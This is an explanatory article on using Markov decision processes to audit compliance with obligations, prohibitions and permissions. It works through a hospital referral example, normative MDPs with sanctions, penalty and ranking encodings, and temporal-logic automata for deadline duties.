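# Auditing compliance with norms using Markov decision processes

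## Markov decision processes, norms and audits

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment where the result of each act depends partly on chance. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the standard way to pose problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The agent can be a program, but it can also be a physician, a clerk or a whole department.

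A norm is a rule that makes conduct obligatory, prohibited or permitted in a given context, such as a clause in a statute or a line in a hospital's privacy policy. An audit compares a record of what someone did with the norms that applied at the time. An MDP explicitly specifies what else the person could have done at each point, how likely each outcome was, and how valuable each outcome was. The record alone lacks this information, and many verdicts depend on it. For example, whether a physician had a good reason to send a patient's record to an outside laboratory depends on what would probably have happened if he had kept it.

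### The parts of the model

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) studies how an auditor could check conduct against rules on the use of personal information. Following its definition, an MDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, t, r, \gamma \rangle$.

- $S$ is a finite set of states. Each state describes the situation at one moment.
- $A$ is a finite set of actions.
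- $t$ is the transition function. It gives the probability $t(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$.
- $r$ is the reward function. It attaches a number $r(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a higher number means a better result by whatever measure the modeller has chosen.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward of 12 that arrives one step from now counts as $12\gamma$, and two steps from now as $12\gamma^2$.

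Tschantz and colleagues liken discounting to inflation. Discounting with $\gamma$ below 1 also keeps the total reward finite, even if the process never ends.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be included in the state. For example, if a laboratory can only work on X-rays, sending it a patient's record is useful only after the X-ray has been taken. The model then needs separate states for before and after the X-ray, even though the act of sending looks the same in both. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a further simplification in MDPs, which is that the agent's observations reveal the state completely. A more general model, the partially observed MDP, drops that assumption.

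A strategy $\sigma$ is a rule that assigns an action $\sigma(s)$ to each state. (Most of the technical literature calls this a "policy", an awkward word where written policies are also under discussion.) The value of a state under a strategy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and keeps to the strategy:

$$V^{\sigma}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, r(s_i, \sigma(s_i))\right], \quad s_0 = s$$

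Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find this number. The Bellman equation breaks it into two pieces, the reward for the present action and the discounted average value of the states that may come next:

$$V^{\sigma}(s) = r(s,\sigma(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} t(s' \mid s, \sigma(s))\, V^{\sigma}(s')$$

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any strategy achieves from $s$. It satisfies the same kind of equation, with the best available action in place of the one that a given strategy prescribes:

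$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a \in A}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} t(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s')\right]$$

The expression in square brackets, usually written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible from then on. A strategy is optimal if, in every state, it picks an action for which $Q^*(s,a)$ equals $V^*(s)$. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal strategy, and often several. An auditor can use the gap between $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ to measure how much a person gave up by doing $a$, by the standard built into the reward function.

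### The hospital referral model

Tschantz and colleagues work through the case of a hospital physician who also owns a private practice. The practice tests for bone damage with a new technique for extracting information from X-rays. The physician X-rays a patient and sends the record to his own practice. He says he needed the test to reach a diagnosis. The hospital's auditor notices that the referral also earns him money.

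The auditor models the physician's situation with six states. In s1 the physician has not yet taken the X-ray. Taking it leads with probability 0.9 to s2, where the image is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis, and with probability 0.1 to s4, where it is not. From s4 he can send the record to his practice for a test. The test succeeds with probability 0.8, which leads to s5, where he can make the diagnosis. It fails with probability 0.2, and then nobody ever reaches a diagnosis. He can also send the record from s2, though he doesn't need to, and this leads to s3, where he still has to make the diagnosis. State s6 is the end, with or without a diagnosis.

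The reward function measures how well an action serves treatment. Making a diagnosis earns 12 and everything else earns 0. The 12 has no unit, and doubling it would change no decision. The model assumes that all diagnoses are equally good and that a second opinion adds nothing. An auditor who doubted either assumption would need a different model.

Tschantz and colleagues leave the discount factor open. Take it to be 0.9. The optimal values then follow by working backwards from the end:

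$$V^*(s_2) = V^*(s_3) = V^*(s_5) = 12$$

$$V^*(s_4) = 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 0) = 8.64$$

$$V^*(s_1) = 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 12 + 0.1 \times 8.64) \approx 10.50$$

| State | Situation | Best action for treatment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | No X-ray yet | Take the X-ray | 10.50 |
| s2 | X-ray permits a diagnosis | Diagnose | 12 |
| s3 | X-ray permits a diagnosis, record sent anyway | Diagnose | 12 |
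| s4 | X-ray not sufficient | Send the record | 8.64 |
| s5 | The practice's test has succeeded | Diagnose | 12 |
| s6 | End | Stop | 0 |

The auditor is interested in the physician's choice at s2, where diagnosing immediately is worth 12 and sending the record first is worth $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, because sending delays the diagnosis by a step and brings no benefit. The discount factor changes the size of this gap, but diagnosing immediately is better for every $\gamma$ below 1, since sending first is worth $12\gamma$. Forwarding the record to a business the physician owns is therefore a pointless delay at s2, but it is the best he can do for the patient at s4, where it is the only way to reach a diagnosis.

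### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

The model does not yet contain any norms. The transition probabilities describe what can happen and the rewards describe what serves treatment, but neither specifies what the physician is permitted to do.

Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, gives working definitions of the basic kinds of norm. An obligation concerns a situation, act or course of action to which someone is legally bound, and failing to achieve or perform it is a violation. A prohibition concerns something that its bearer should avoid, and here doing it is the violation. The two are interchangeable in logic, since a prohibition of $p$ is an obligation of not-$p$. In the notation of deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions, $\mathbf{O}(p \mid q)$ means that $p$ is obligatory when $q$ holds, $\mathbf{F}(p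 \mid q)$ means that it is forbidden, and

$$\mathbf{F}(p \mid q) \equiv \mathbf{O}(\neg p \mid q)$$

Governatori stresses that such norms differ from other constraints in that people can break them. A prohibited transition can occur, unlike one with probability zero, and the process continues after it.

Unlike an obligation or a prohibition, a permission cannot be violated. Auditors also need to distinguish two senses of permission. In the weaker sense, which Governatori adopts, an act is permitted if no norm to the contrary is in force. In the stronger sense, a norm explicitly permits the act, overriding a prohibition that would otherwise apply. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates the stronger sense with traffic law, under which drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe.

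The difference between weak and strong permission matters when the rules change. If a hospital has no rule about outside referrals, physicians may make them only in the weak sense, and that permission ends when the hospital forbids disclosing records to outside parties. If the hospital has instead written that a physician may consult an outside specialist whenever an X-ray does not suffice for a diagnosis, the new prohibition conflicts with this explicit permission, and somebody has to decide which prevails. An auditor who finds no rule against an act should therefore check whether a rule explicitly permits it or no rule covers it.

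All the norms so far regulate conduct. Others define the terms used in those norms, and have the form "in context $c$, $A$ counts as $B$". Philosophers call the defining norms constitutive and the others regulative. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives the example of a shop. A camera can record the brute fact that someone took an item and left without paying. The theft is an institutional fact, which exists only because a rule makes leaving without paying count as theft. The rule can depend on context. For example, the same act does not count as theft if the person is the manager of the store. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), which defines a format for legal rules that computers can process, lists the classification of norms as constitutive or prescriptive among its features.

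Auditors depend on constitutive norms more than they may notice. A log contains brute facts, such as that a certain account transmitted a certain file at 14:05, whereas a prohibition is worded in terms such as "disclosure". Neufeld's traffic example needs two definitions before a machine can apply it. Turning right must count as proceeding, and moving within, say, a metre of another object must count as unsafe. In the hospital, the rule would be that sending a record to a practice owned by a member of staff counts as disclosing it to an outside party. The prohibition covers the physician's act only if that rule is in place, so the whole case may depend on a definition that he disputes.

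### Traces, strategies and intentions

"Did the physician comply?" can mean several things. The plainest reading concerns a single trace, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. Governatori defines a trace as compliant with a set of norms if it violates none of them. To check this, an auditor goes through the trace step by step and determines which norms were in force at each point. The auditor usually has only a log of the trace, and the log may have gaps.

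Another reading concerns the strategy behind the trace. The same strategy produces different traces depending on chance, and some of them may comply while others do not. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, call a business process fully compliant if every possible trace complies, partially compliant if at least one does, and not compliant if none does. These definitions also apply to a strategy in an MDP if the possible traces are those with a probability above zero.

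In the hospital model, the strategy that is best for treatment is only partially compliant if the hospital forbids all disclosure to outside parties, with no exceptions. Nine patients in ten have a clear X-ray, and their traces comply, but for the tenth the physician sends the record and breaks the rule. An auditor who samples ten unrelated cases has about a 35 per cent chance ($0.9^{10}$) of finding no violation. Compliant traces are therefore weak evidence that a strategy is fully compliant when the situation in which it breaks the rule is rare, whereas a single violating trace proves that it is not. If the hospital adds the explicit permission for cases in which the X-ray does not suffice, and that permission prevails over the prohibition, the same strategy becomes fully compliant.

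Questions about every possible trace can also be much harder to answer. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that, for business processes without loops, checking full compliance is coNP-complete even with a single obligation that is always in force, provided the obligation can be a compound formula, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Their process models are diagrams with choices and parallel branches, and a small diagram can represent an enormous number of traces. An MDP written out state by state is easier to check, at least for norms that concern only the present state and action, because the auditor can go through each state the strategy can reach and check what the strategy prescribes there. But the list of states can itself become enormous.

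Neither reading depends on the physician's motive. Two physicians may both send a record from s4, one because the patient needs the test and the other because he wants the fee, and leave identical traces. They may even follow identical strategies. For many norms, motive is irrelevant. A driver who keeps to the speed limit out of fear of the police has still complied, and Governatori's definitions of obligation and prohibition do not refer to motives. But some norms restrict the purposes for which people may do something, so compliance depends on their state of mind. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an auditor observes behaviour and not the planning that led to it. They consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule that allows an act for one purpose only. An auditor can sometimes establish that the physician behaved as an obedient one would have, in which case he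 is at worst doing "the right things even if for the wrong reasons".

### Prevention and audit

An institution can also try to prevent violations. Governatori distinguishes preventative measures from detective ones, which identify violations after the fact, and corrective ones, which limit the consequences. He favours prevention, arguing that checks hard-coded into a company's systems become very difficult to maintain as the rules and the business change. His tool, Regorous, takes a model of a business process and a formal version of the regulations, generates the possible traces and reports those that break a rule. In 2012 he and an industry partner tried it on the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code, which they translated by hand into 176 rules. Regorous found several areas in which the partner's existing processes did not comply with the code, including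 some that the partner's own analysts had not known about.

Governatori argues that if software then runs the process exactly as designed, later audits may become unnecessary. This condition fails wherever people have discretion over what to do and when, as they normally do in a hospital.

The most thorough way to prevent a prohibited action is to make it impossible. A computer system can do this simply by greying out a menu item. In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Bench-Capon doubts that the approach works well elsewhere. Legislatures can rarely make an act impossible, and an army that wants its machine gunners to stay at their posts cannot decently chain them to their guns. It can threaten deserters with punishment or instil loyalty, but both leave desertion possible. Making an act impossible is also often a mistake. Bench-Capon imagines two trains that share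 a single-track tunnel, with a rule that keeps the eastbound train out until the westbound one is clear. If the westbound train breaks down inside, sending the eastbound train in slowly may be the only way to rescue the stranded passengers, and a barrier that no driver could override would prevent this.

An audit comes too late to prevent a violation, but an auditor can use more information than was available to a barrier. By the time of the audit, the log may include the X-ray's findings and whether the practice's test succeeded. Tschantz and colleagues concentrate on audits after the fact for the related reason that judging an act's purpose often requires the perspective of a trusted person looking back on it.

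The two approaches can share much of their software. Neufeld's normative supervisor, a program that derives from a set of norms what an agent may do in its present state, originally removed the non-compliant actions and let the agent choose among the rest. The 2022 version lets the agent choose any action, then checks that action, and the agent is punished during training if it breaks a norm. Checking is simpler because the program only has to determine whether the norms forbid one particular action, rather than work out the whole set of compliant ones. Regorous can also serve both approaches. Where a company has no well-defined process models but logs its business events, Governatori proposes replaying each logged case through the same algorithm that checks a design in advance.

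## Writing prohibitions and obligations into a Markov decision process

There are several ways to add norms to an MDP, and the choice can change the verdict on an act. In *Using Normative Markov Decision Processes for Evaluating Electronic Contracts*, Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) define a normative MDP as an ordinary MDP with a separate, human-readable set of norms, the sanctions for breaking them and the probability of detecting a violation. The framework grew out of a 2010 paper on agents that weigh whether to obey norms, and the series of papers continued until 2016.

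### The parts of a norm

Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi give the most compact definition in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014), where a norm $q$ is a tuple $\langle \delta, X, E, \kappa \rangle$.

- $\delta$ is the deontic modality, either obligation or prohibition.
- $X$ is the context, the set of states in which the norm applies.
- $E$ is the set of target states within $X$, which the norm prohibits or makes obligatory.
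- $\kappa$ is the sanction, a pair $\langle \rho, \varphi \rangle$. The penalty $\rho(s)$ is what a violator pays in state $s$, and $\varphi(s)$ is the state to which the enforcer then moves the violator.

The states that violate the norm follow directly:

$$S_q = \begin{cases} E & \text{if } \delta \text{ is a prohibition} \\ X \setminus E & \text{if } \delta \text{ is an obligation} \end{cases}$$

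A separate detection function $D(q,s)$ gives the probability that the enforcer notices a violation of $q$ in state $s$.

Suppose the hospital forbids physicians to send a record to an outside party when the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis. The context is $X = \{s_2, s_3\}$, the two states in which the X-ray suffices, and the target is $E = \{s_3\}$, where the physician has sent the record. The only violating state is $s_3$. If the hospital instead obliges physicians to keep the record in these circumstances, then $E = \{s_2\}$, and the set of violating states, $X \setminus E$, is again $\{s_3\}$.

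The context matters more for obligations than for prohibitions. Widening $X$ to all six states would not change the prohibition, because only the states in $E$ violate it. But it would make the obligation absurd, because every state except s2 would violate it, including the one before the X-ray. An auditor who translates a written duty into this form should therefore check its context especially carefully.

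A norm on states can also miss conduct that the states do not record. The blanket version of the hospital's rule forbids all disclosure to outside parties, and the obvious target set is $\{s_3, s_5\}$, the states that follow a referral. But when the physician sends a record from $s_4$, the test fails one time in five, and the process goes straight to $s_6$. Compliant cases also end in $s_6$, so the auditor can't add it to the target set, and the norm would miss one in five referrals from $s_4$.

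The problem is worse under the definition that *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms* (Nickles and Rettinger, 2009) takes from deontic logic. Under this definition, an action is forbidden if it always leads to a state marked as undesirable. If s3 and s5 are marked, sending the record from s4 is not forbidden, because it sometimes leads to s6. The auditor can fix the model by splitting s6 into two end states, according to whether the record left the hospital, or by attaching the norm to the action of sending instead of to its results.

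### Removing the action or attaching a sanction

Regimentation encodes the narrower prohibition, the one on reaching s3, by deleting "send" from the actions available at s2, which makes s3 unreachable. No value in the model changes, because diagnosing immediately was already the best choice for treatment. The blanket rule also removes "send" at s4, which lowers the value of s4 from 8.64 to 0 and the value of s1 from 10.50 to 9.72. The drop of 0.78 at s1 is the treatment value that the average patient loses under the rule. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, also quantify what an agent loses by complying, using one type of agent that always obeys the norms and another that pursues its own interest.

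Regimentation is less helpful once a violation has happened. If the log shows that a physician sent a record from s2, no path through the regimented model matches the log. The auditor learns that something is wrong, but the same mismatch would appear if a clerk had entered the wrong code or the modeller had misunderstood the software. The model also contains nothing about what should happen next.

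Enforcement keeps the action and attaches a sanction to its result. Say the hospital notices a record in s3 with probability 0.25, charges the physician a penalty of 4 and takes him off the case, which moves him to s6 before he can make the diagnosis. The penalty has to be in the same units as the 12 for a diagnosis. The value of s3 falls from 12 to

$$0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times (-4) = 8$$

and sending the record from s2 is now worth $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, compared with 12 for diagnosing immediately. Before the norm it was worth 10.8. The sanction has widened the gap from 1.2 to 4.8, although whether this deters a physician who wants the fee depends on the size of the fee.

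Because the model now represents the violation, the auditor can recognise it in the log and check what followed. The auditor can therefore audit the hospital as well as the physician. If the log contains 100 such referrals, the hospital should have sanctioned about 25 of them. If it sanctioned two, either it detects far fewer violations than it claims or it ignores the ones it finds. This approach requires someone to monitor behaviour. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* points out that enforcement works only if the monitor can observe actions and recognise them as compliant or not.

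The forced change of state can trap the agent in a loop. Suppose the hospital returns the record and puts the physician back in s2 instead of removing him from the case. If he cares only about money and the fee exceeds the expected penalty, his best strategy is to send the record again each time it comes back. With a detection probability of 0.25, this only delays the diagnosis, but if the hospital noticed every referral and the fee still exceeded the penalty, the patient would never be diagnosed. In *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (2018), Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues criticised an earlier normative MDP for this kind of loop, in which sending violators to a fixed state can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal.

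### Linked copies of the model

Some sanctions have lasting effects. A hospital might withdraw a physician's right to make referrals, for example, which changes what he can do for every later patient. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) models such sanctions with copies of the MDP. Its norms apply to an action in a state, such as sending from s2. Its sanctions change which actions the agent can take afterwards, or how likely those actions are to succeed, rather than imposing fines.

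The construction starts from the original MDP, which contains no norms. For each norm that the agent might consider breaking, the modeller makes a copy with the same states and writes the sanction into it. In the hospital's copy, "send" is missing everywhere. The modeller then redirects the violating action. If the hospital detects a violation with probability $P$, the new transition probabilities are

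$$t'(s_3^{\text{copy}} \mid s_2, \text{send}) = P \cdot t(s_3 \mid s_2, \text{send})$$

$$t'(s_3 \mid s_2, \text{send}) = (1-P) \cdot t(s_3 \mid s_2, \text{send})$$

With $P = 0.25$, the physician moves to the copy one time in four and otherwise continues in the original. Any standard method for solving MDPs can then find the best strategy for the combined model, where the value of sending already accounts for the possible sanction.

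The copy is needed because of the Markov property. Whether the hospital has caught the physician affects what he can do later, so the present state has to include it. (Norms that depend on the order of past events require extra states for the same reason.)

The hospital model ends after one patient, so losing the right to refer doesn't affect the physician, who has no further use for it. The auditor has to extend the model so that s6 leads to the next patient. In the copy, each later patient's value at s1 is 9.72 instead of 10.50. This shows a flaw in the sanction. Unlike a fine, it harms the one patient in ten whose X-ray isn't clear enough, and who now gets no diagnosis.

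The 2010 construction also includes regimentation, but with a different meaning. For each norm that the agent would not consider breaking, Fagundes and colleagues delete the prohibited action or, if the norm is an obligation, every action except the obligatory one. These deletions describe the agent's attitude, whereas a greyed-out menu item describes what the hospital's software allows. A physician who never thinks of breaking a rule can still break it, so an auditor who deletes the action because of the physician's good character assumes the compliance that the audit was supposed to check.

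The number of copies also grows with the number of norms. If only one sanction can apply at a time, ten norms need ten copies besides the original. If sanctions can accumulate, they need 1,024 versions, one for each combination. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues object to building all the norms into the states because of this growth and because adding or removing one norm means recalculating the whole model. They instead solve a smaller MDP for each group of norms that can be active together, and switch between these MDPs as the situation changes. This saves no work if all the norms interact.

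### Penalties, limits and rankings

The encodings so far place the norm in the actions, the states or the transitions. Neufeld leaves these unchanged and adds a second reward function that records only violations. This function assigns a fixed negative number, taken here to be −1, to each action that is forbidden in the current state, and 0 to every other action. Each action then has two values in each state, $Q_x(s,a)$ for the task and $Q_N(s,a)$ for the norms.

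Under the blanket rule, treatment and compliance conflict in state s4, where the X-ray does not suffice. Sending the record has a treatment value of 8.64 but counts as one violation, so $Q_N = -1$. Doing nothing has a value of 0 on both measures. What the physician ought to do depends on how the modeller combines the two measures.

One method is to add them up with a weight $w$ on violations:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_x(s,a) + w\, Q_N(s,a)$$

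With $w = 5$, sending is worth $8.64 - 5 = 3.64$, which is more than 0, so the best strategy breaks the rule. A strict ranking forbids sending. It first keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_N$, then uses $Q_x$ to choose among them. Sending has a $Q_N$ of −1, so it is eliminated before the treatment value is considered, and this would still happen if a diagnosis were worth 12 million.

A high enough weight gives the same result as the ranking, and Neufeld cites a proof that such a weight always exists if some strategy is best in every state on the violation measure. In the hospital example, any weight above 8.64 works. But the threshold depends on the scale of the task reward. Doubling the 12 for a diagnosis would change no decision in the model without norms, but with a weighted penalty it raises the threshold to 17.28, so a weight of 10 no longer prevents the referral. Neufeld also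 proves that the size of the penalty is irrelevant, but only for strategies that are best on the violation measure alone, not for those chosen by adding violations and treatment into one sum. Multiplying all the penalties by the same factor doesn't change which strategies are best on the violation measure, but it can change which have the best sum.

A third possibility is to put a hard limit $d$ on the expected number of violations and maximise the task reward within it:

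$$\max_{\sigma} V_x^{\sigma}(s_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of violations}\right] \le d$$

Under the best strategy for treatment, the physician sends one record in ten, so the expected number of violations per patient is 0.1. A limit of 0.1 allows this strategy, and a limit of 0 rules it out. With a limit of 0.05, the physician does best by sending the record for half of the patients in s4, chosen at random. This requires strategies that can assign probabilities to actions, and it means that two patients with equally unclear X-rays get different treatment. If a physician's limit is above zero, a single referral doesn't show that he broke the norm, because the norm restricts an average.

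Neufeld's version of the ranking includes a threshold that resembles such a limit, because all actions above it count as equally compliant. But the threshold applies separately in each state. With a threshold of −0.1, sending from s4 still fails because it is certain to be a violation there, even though the average over all patients is only 0.1.

| Encoding of the blanket rule | What the physician does at s4 | Treatment value at s1 | A permitted action is one that |
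|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Cannot send | 9.72 | stays on the list of actions |
| Weighted penalty, $w = 5$ | Sends | 10.50 | incurs no penalty |
| Limit of 0.05 violations | Sends in half of the cases | 10.11 | does not count towards the limit |
| Strict ranking | Does not send | 9.72 | loses no rank as a violation |

Deletion and ranking agree here, but when every available action breaks some norm, deletion leaves the agent with nothing to do, while ranking still selects the least bad action. Neufeld's definitions discount violations in the same way as rewards, so which action is least bad depends partly on when the violations occur. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for $2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.96$, slightly less than one violation today.

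The right encoding depends on the norm. A parking charge is close to a weighted penalty, because the city accepts the parking as long as drivers pay. A service agreement that allows 5 per cent of deliveries to be late is a limit. A ban on disclosing medical records seems closer to a strict ranking, although the patient in s4 is a reason to doubt that the hospital wants no exceptions. An auditor who can't tell from the text which encoding fits should probably report the treatment value and the number of rules broken separately, because a single total would hide a choice of weight that the hospital never made. For the referral, the treatment value is 8.64 and the number of rules broken is one.

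Neufeld compared some of these encodings on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points for eating a ghost but the norms forbid it. An ordinary learning program ate 0.851 ghosts per game and won 68.5 per cent of its games. Programs trained with the weighted penalty and with the ranking learned the same strategy and ate 0.142 ghosts per game. When the normative supervisor removed forbidden actions from the ordinary program's options during play, the program ate no ghosts but won only 46.6 per cent of its games, because it had never learned to plan around the norms. Combining penalised training with the removal of forbidden actions worked best. That program won 86.3 per cent of its games and ate 0.001 ghosts per game.

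The combination almost eliminated the violations, so most of those that remained after penalised training must have been avoidable. The mathematical results guarantee that the best strategy complies, but not that training finds it. A penalty in the training set-up is therefore evidence of what the developers wanted to discourage, but an auditor still has to check what the program does.

### What becomes of permission

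In all of these encodings, an action is permitted if no norm prohibits it. The tuple of Fagundes and colleagues has no modality for permission, and Nickles and Rettinger define permission as the absence of a prohibition. This is permission in the weak sense, so the model does not represent explicit permissions.

For example, one hospital might forbid only referrals that the X-ray makes unnecessary. Another might forbid all disclosure but explicitly permit physicians to consult an outside specialist when the X-ray is not enough. The violating state is s3 in both cases, so the two normative MDPs are identical. However, a later ban on disclosure would conflict with a written permission only at the second hospital.

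Neufeld keeps explicit permissions, but stores them outside the MDP. A logic program works out whether an action is forbidden, and an explicit permission blocks that conclusion before the agent receives any penalty. When Neufeld added a rule that permitted Pac-Man to eat the ghost, the penalised programs went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the program without norms. Their behaviour did not show whether eating the ghost was explicitly permitted or there was no rule about it, so an auditor needs the rulebook as well as the model.

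### Contracts for aircraft engines

The main worked example of a normative MDP comes from the aerospace aftermarket, the business of maintaining aircraft after their sale. In *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues describe how a breach by a parts supplier at the bottom of this market's long supply chains can easily cascade upwards. In *Representing and Evaluating Electronic Contracts with Normative Markov Decision Processes*, Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) simulate this market and model an engine manufacturer deciding which contracts to sign with airline operators and suppliers of engine parts.

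The clauses of each set of contracts become norms, with their sanctions and detection probabilities. An algorithm identifies the states that violate each norm. The manufacturer then computes a strategy that accounts for the norms and sanctions, and calculates the strategy's expected utility and its risk of violating the contracts. The risk depends on the strategy as well as the wording of the contract, so the same clause may be much riskier for a manufacturer that doesn't keep spare parts in stock than for one that does.

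Once the strategy is fixed, the agent has no choices left and the MDP reduces to a chain of states with known probabilities. A standard way to find the risk in such a chain is to calculate the probability $h^{\sigma}(s)$ of ever entering a violating state from $s$ under strategy $\sigma$:

$$h^{\sigma}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in S_q \\ \sum_{s'} t(s' \mid s, \sigma(s))\, h^{\sigma}(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

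with $h^{\sigma} = 0$ in an end state that does not violate the norm. For the hospital's blanket rule and the strategy that is best for treatment, this gives $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ if the violating states are s3 and s5. The true figure is 0.1. The missing 2 per cent are the patients whose records the physician sent and whose tests failed, and they return to the calculation only when the auditor splits s6.

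The 2012 papers present the calculation as a step before signing, but an auditor can repeat it afterwards with the information the manufacturer had at the time. If the manufacturer's own best strategy carried a 30 per cent risk of breach at signing, the manufacturer will find it hard to blame a late delivery on bad luck.

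## Norms that depend on history, allow exceptions or conflict

The encodings so far attach each violation to a single state or action, which works only if the present situation determines whether someone is breaking the norm. Suppose a records clerk who opens a patient's record must report the access to the hospital's privacy office within two steps. No action breaks this rule by itself. Sorting the mail is usually harmless, but it is a violation if the clerk opened a record two steps ago and still hasn't reported it.

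Separation of duties raises the same problem. If clerks may not approve payments they requested themselves, whether an approval is compliant depends on who made the earlier request. Rules about repeated breaches also depend on history. A hospital that suspends staff after their third late report must keep count, because the third late report looks the same as the first.

An auditor can handle norms that depend on history by adding the relevant history to the states. Adding enough history without adding all of it is difficult, but temporal logic offers a systematic way to do it.

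### From a deadline to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events:

- $\bigcirc p$ means that $p$ is true at the next step.
- $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\Box p$ means that $p$ is true now and at every later step.
- $p \,\mathcal{U}\, q$ means that $q$ becomes true at some point and $p$ is true until then.

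The original logic describes sequences that never end. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use a variant for finite traces, which suits an audit better because every log ends somewhere. The clerk complies with the reporting duty if

$$\Box\big(\text{access} \rightarrow \bigcirc(\text{report} \lor \bigcirc\,\text{report})\big)$$

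and violates it if

$$\Diamond\big(\text{access} \land \bigcirc(\neg\text{report} \land \bigcirc\,\neg\text{report})\big)$$

These formulas can both be false at once. If the last entry in the log is an access, the first formula is false because there is no next step in which to report, and the second is false because the deadline hasn't passed. The duty is still open, so the auditor shouldn't record either verdict.

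Software can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, a simple device that reads a trace step by step and remembers only what the formula requires. The reporting duty needs four automaton states:

| Automaton state | If the clerk reports | If the clerk opens a record | If the clerk does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0: no report due | q0 | q1 | q0 |
| q1: two steps left | q0 | q2 | q2 |
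| q2: one step left | q0 | qV | qV |
| qV: deadline missed | qV | qV | qV |

One report covers all earlier accesses, and opening another record doesn't extend the deadline.

In an MDP with only two states, the clerk is either at her desk or away helping with an emergency. At her desk she can open a record, report or do other work, and after each of these actions an emergency calls her away with probability 0.2. An emergency takes one step, during which she can't report, and then she returns to her desk.

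The combined model, or product, pairs each MDP state $s$ with each automaton state $q$. The MDP determines the probabilities, and the automaton moves along with the clerk's actions:

$$t^{\times}\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} t(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if the automaton moves from } q \text{ to } q' \text{ on } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two states become $2 \times 4 = 8$, and the clerk can reach all of them. The violation can now be identified from the present state, as the encodings of the previous section require.

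The larger model can also describe compliance. In the two-state MDP, a strategy assigns one action to being at the desk, so it can't make reporting depend on whether the clerk has opened a record. In the combined model, a strategy of reporting at the first opportunity never misses the deadline. A strategy of doing other work first and reporting at the last moment breaks the rule after 16 per cent of accesses, because the clerk is at her desk after the access with probability 0.8 and an emergency then takes up the last step with probability 0.2. An auditor can therefore distinguish a clerk who was unlucky from one whose habits made a late report likely.

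The combined model can become very large. A deadline of 30 steps needs 32 automaton states, and the state counts of separate norms multiply. Ten duties like this one would turn the two states into as many as $2 \times 4^{10}$, about 2.1 million. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) acknowledge in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that their method's time and memory requirements grow exponentially with the number of norms. An auditor who only wants to know whether a log contains a violation can avoid this growth by running each automaton along the log separately. Working out what the clerk could have done instead requires the combined model.

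Separation of duties needs a three-state automaton for each clerk and payment. The clerk has not requested the payment, has requested it, or has requested and then approved it. Other duties end with an event instead of a count of steps. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish achievement obligations, which require something at least once before a deadline, from maintenance obligations, which require it continuously until then. If $\beta$ triggers the duty, $\alpha$ is its content and $\delta$ is the deadline, the violations are

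$$\Diamond\big(\beta \land (\neg\alpha \,\mathcal{U}\, \delta)\big) \quad \text{(achievement)} \qquad\qquad \Diamond\big(\beta \land (\neg\delta \,\mathcal{U}\, \neg\alpha)\big) \quad \text{(maintenance)}$$

One test of an achievement obligation used a grid game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. With a penalty of 50 for failing to reach the market before sunset, the trained program took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

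### Counting breaches and rewarding compliance

In the clerk's automaton, one missed deadline leads permanently to qV. That is enough for a verdict on the whole trace, but it hides every later breach and gives a program in training no reason to meet the next deadline after missing one. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it goes back one step, so that the violation counts again for as long as it continues.

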